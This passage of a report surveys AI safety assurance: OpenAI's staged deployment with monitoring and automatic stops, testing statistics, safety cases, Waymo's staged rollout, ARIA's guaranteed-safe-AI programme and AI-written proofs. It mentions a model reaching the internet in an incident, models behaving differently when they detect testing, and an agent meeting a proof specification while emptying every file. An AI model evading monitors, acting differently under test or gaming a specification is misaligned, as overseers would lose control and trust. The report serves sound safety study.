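OpenAI published its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The company widens the settings in which a model works, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next setting. The table draws on the account in 日本時事新聞. Here alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

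| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Evidence needed to move on | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Behaviour with real data and the internet |
| Staff use | The internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of alerts from staff use, with outside testing for the most capable models | Strangers who try to misuse the model |
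| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations | – | Rare failures and new uses |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it sensibly starts with isolation and gives a model more access as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. Some of this evidence is quite realistic. For example, the company replays records of its own programmers' work with a coding agent to see how a new model would act.

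Still, the evidence for each step always comes from a narrower setting than the one the model is about to enter. Berkenkamp and colleagues face the same problem with their pendulum, and solve it by proving that the system can recover from every state it visits while collecting data. OpenAI has no such proof, and relies on noticing trouble and stopping the model. In the September incident, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours after that. The company now stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. These measures still depend on detecting the problem, and stopping a model can't retrieve what it has already sent.

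With tests alone, a company would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in a million goes badly wrong. If ten million people each give an agent one task a day, even that failure rate would allow up to ten failures a day on average. The trials also have to resemble real use, so the count starts again when the model gets a new tool or a new group of users. A capable model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

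OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, to make the reasoning behind each step more explicit. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the same rigour is difficult to achieve for AI, because new kinds of behaviour emerge as models become more capable.

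A safety case can contain proofs. For example, an engineer might prove that a permission system enforces its policy, test how often the model tries to get around it, and argue from both that the risk is low. The conclusion would be no more reliable than the least reliable of these steps.

The decision to move on also rests with people. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For the higher "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal group recommends what counts as sufficient, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A launch date may influence the leaders' decision, whereas it would not affect a verifier's result of "unknown".

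Even so, the process has delayed work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the DNS incident. Such a pause resembles keeping the old shield when a new one fails its check, except that OpenAI paused after a failure had already occurred.

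### Waymo's streets and freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has been widening the range of settings where its system operates for longer than any AI company has. It opened its driverless service to the public in a Phoenix suburb in 2020, then expanded city by city. It let employees ride on freeways before offering freeway trips to the public in late 2025.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving where the cars already operate, and more convincing than any proof about a simplified road would be. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance,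 at the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

An average also gives little information about rare situations. In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Its city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

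Because Waymo had expanded in stages, it could give up freeways, its newest setting, in a day and keep the rest, since the evidence about city streets didn't depend on freeways. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw a tool in the same way. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so releasing the model's weights is a stage the company can't reverse.

If driverless cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, a few strange failures are tolerable. The same trade may not be acceptable for an agent that could help somebody make a biological weapon. One failure might outweigh millions of useful answers, so average performance in ordinary use would be the wrong measure of safety.

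### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for stronger assurance in such cases: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the outside world; a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. When certainty is impossible, the proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

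The control methods in this report already have this structure. For a drone, the dynamics are the world model, "never touch an obstacle" is the specification, and a program such as alpha-beta-CROWN is the verifier. The proposal is ambitious because it extends the same structure to advanced AI, whose effects involve people, companies and living things.

Dickson (2024) doubts that this is possible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that a proof describes symbols, so in the physical world it can at best cover a rough approximation of a system's behaviour over a short time. For example, nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. He adds that a proof isn't enough on its own, because somebody has to inspect the real machine to confirm that the proof applies to it.

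Supporters can answer that engineers have always relied on approximate models with safety margins, and that even a limited proof requires people to write down their assumptions. The control examples support both sides, because useful guarantees exist for drones and cars, but they cover short time horizons and rely on simple models. Extending them to a whole society would take much more than a faster verifier.

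Dalrymple put the idea into practice through a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. Its first aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do.

It has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced the end of a planned phase to develop specialized AI for the task, because ordinary frontier models were gaining the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that phase to verification tools. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on applications such as energy grids and supply chains. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, explains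 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that now builds open-source tools to help teams of AI agents write verified software. The programme is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Under Ammann's plan, the programme will end in late 2027.

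This is much less ambitious than certifying what an AI system does in the world, but it is sensible. A programming language defines exactly what each instruction does, so software needs a much simpler world model than a power grid does. Ammann also points to a past success with seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The same kind of proof could strengthen the interpreter in CaMeL or a sandbox's isolation, as long as the specification covers every channel.

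### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about software used to require too much expert labour for most projects. AI is quickly removing that obstacle. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, finished the work in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

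A small program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that write it. This makes writing proofs a good task for an AI that might cut corners. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple says a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover all cases.

AI may help less with proofs about neural networks. Ammann hopes that AI will find certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, that are far easier to check than to find, but certificates for neural networks often aren't. Checking Li and colleagues' cart-pole took about ten times as long as training the controller and its Lyapunov function together. A verifier spends most of its time checking millions of small pieces, and an AI that writes proofs can speed this up only if it finds an argument that covers many pieces at once.

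A short proof about a network's behavior requires some understanding of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. A better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, but every part they couldn't explain added an error to the bound on accuracy, and these errors built up. AI agents could explain far more of a network than people have time for. But if parts of a large model follow no simple rule, there may be no short proof to find.

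Somebody has to choose which theorem to prove, even if the prover has unlimited skill. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the classification decades before Axiom Math's agents began. Nobody has a comparable statement for a safe AI system, and small mistakes in one can matter a great deal. For example, an engineer might ask for a proof that an agent never deletes a file outside its own folder. The agent could satisfy this and still replace every file on the computer with an empty one.

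Ammann writes that as proofs get larger and easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore also funds tools that help people write specifications and find gaps in them, for instance by showing strange cases that a draft would allow. AI can suggest thousands of such cases and would probably find the empty files at once. People still have to decide which cases they would accept, and they often disagree when the cases concern honesty or good judgement.
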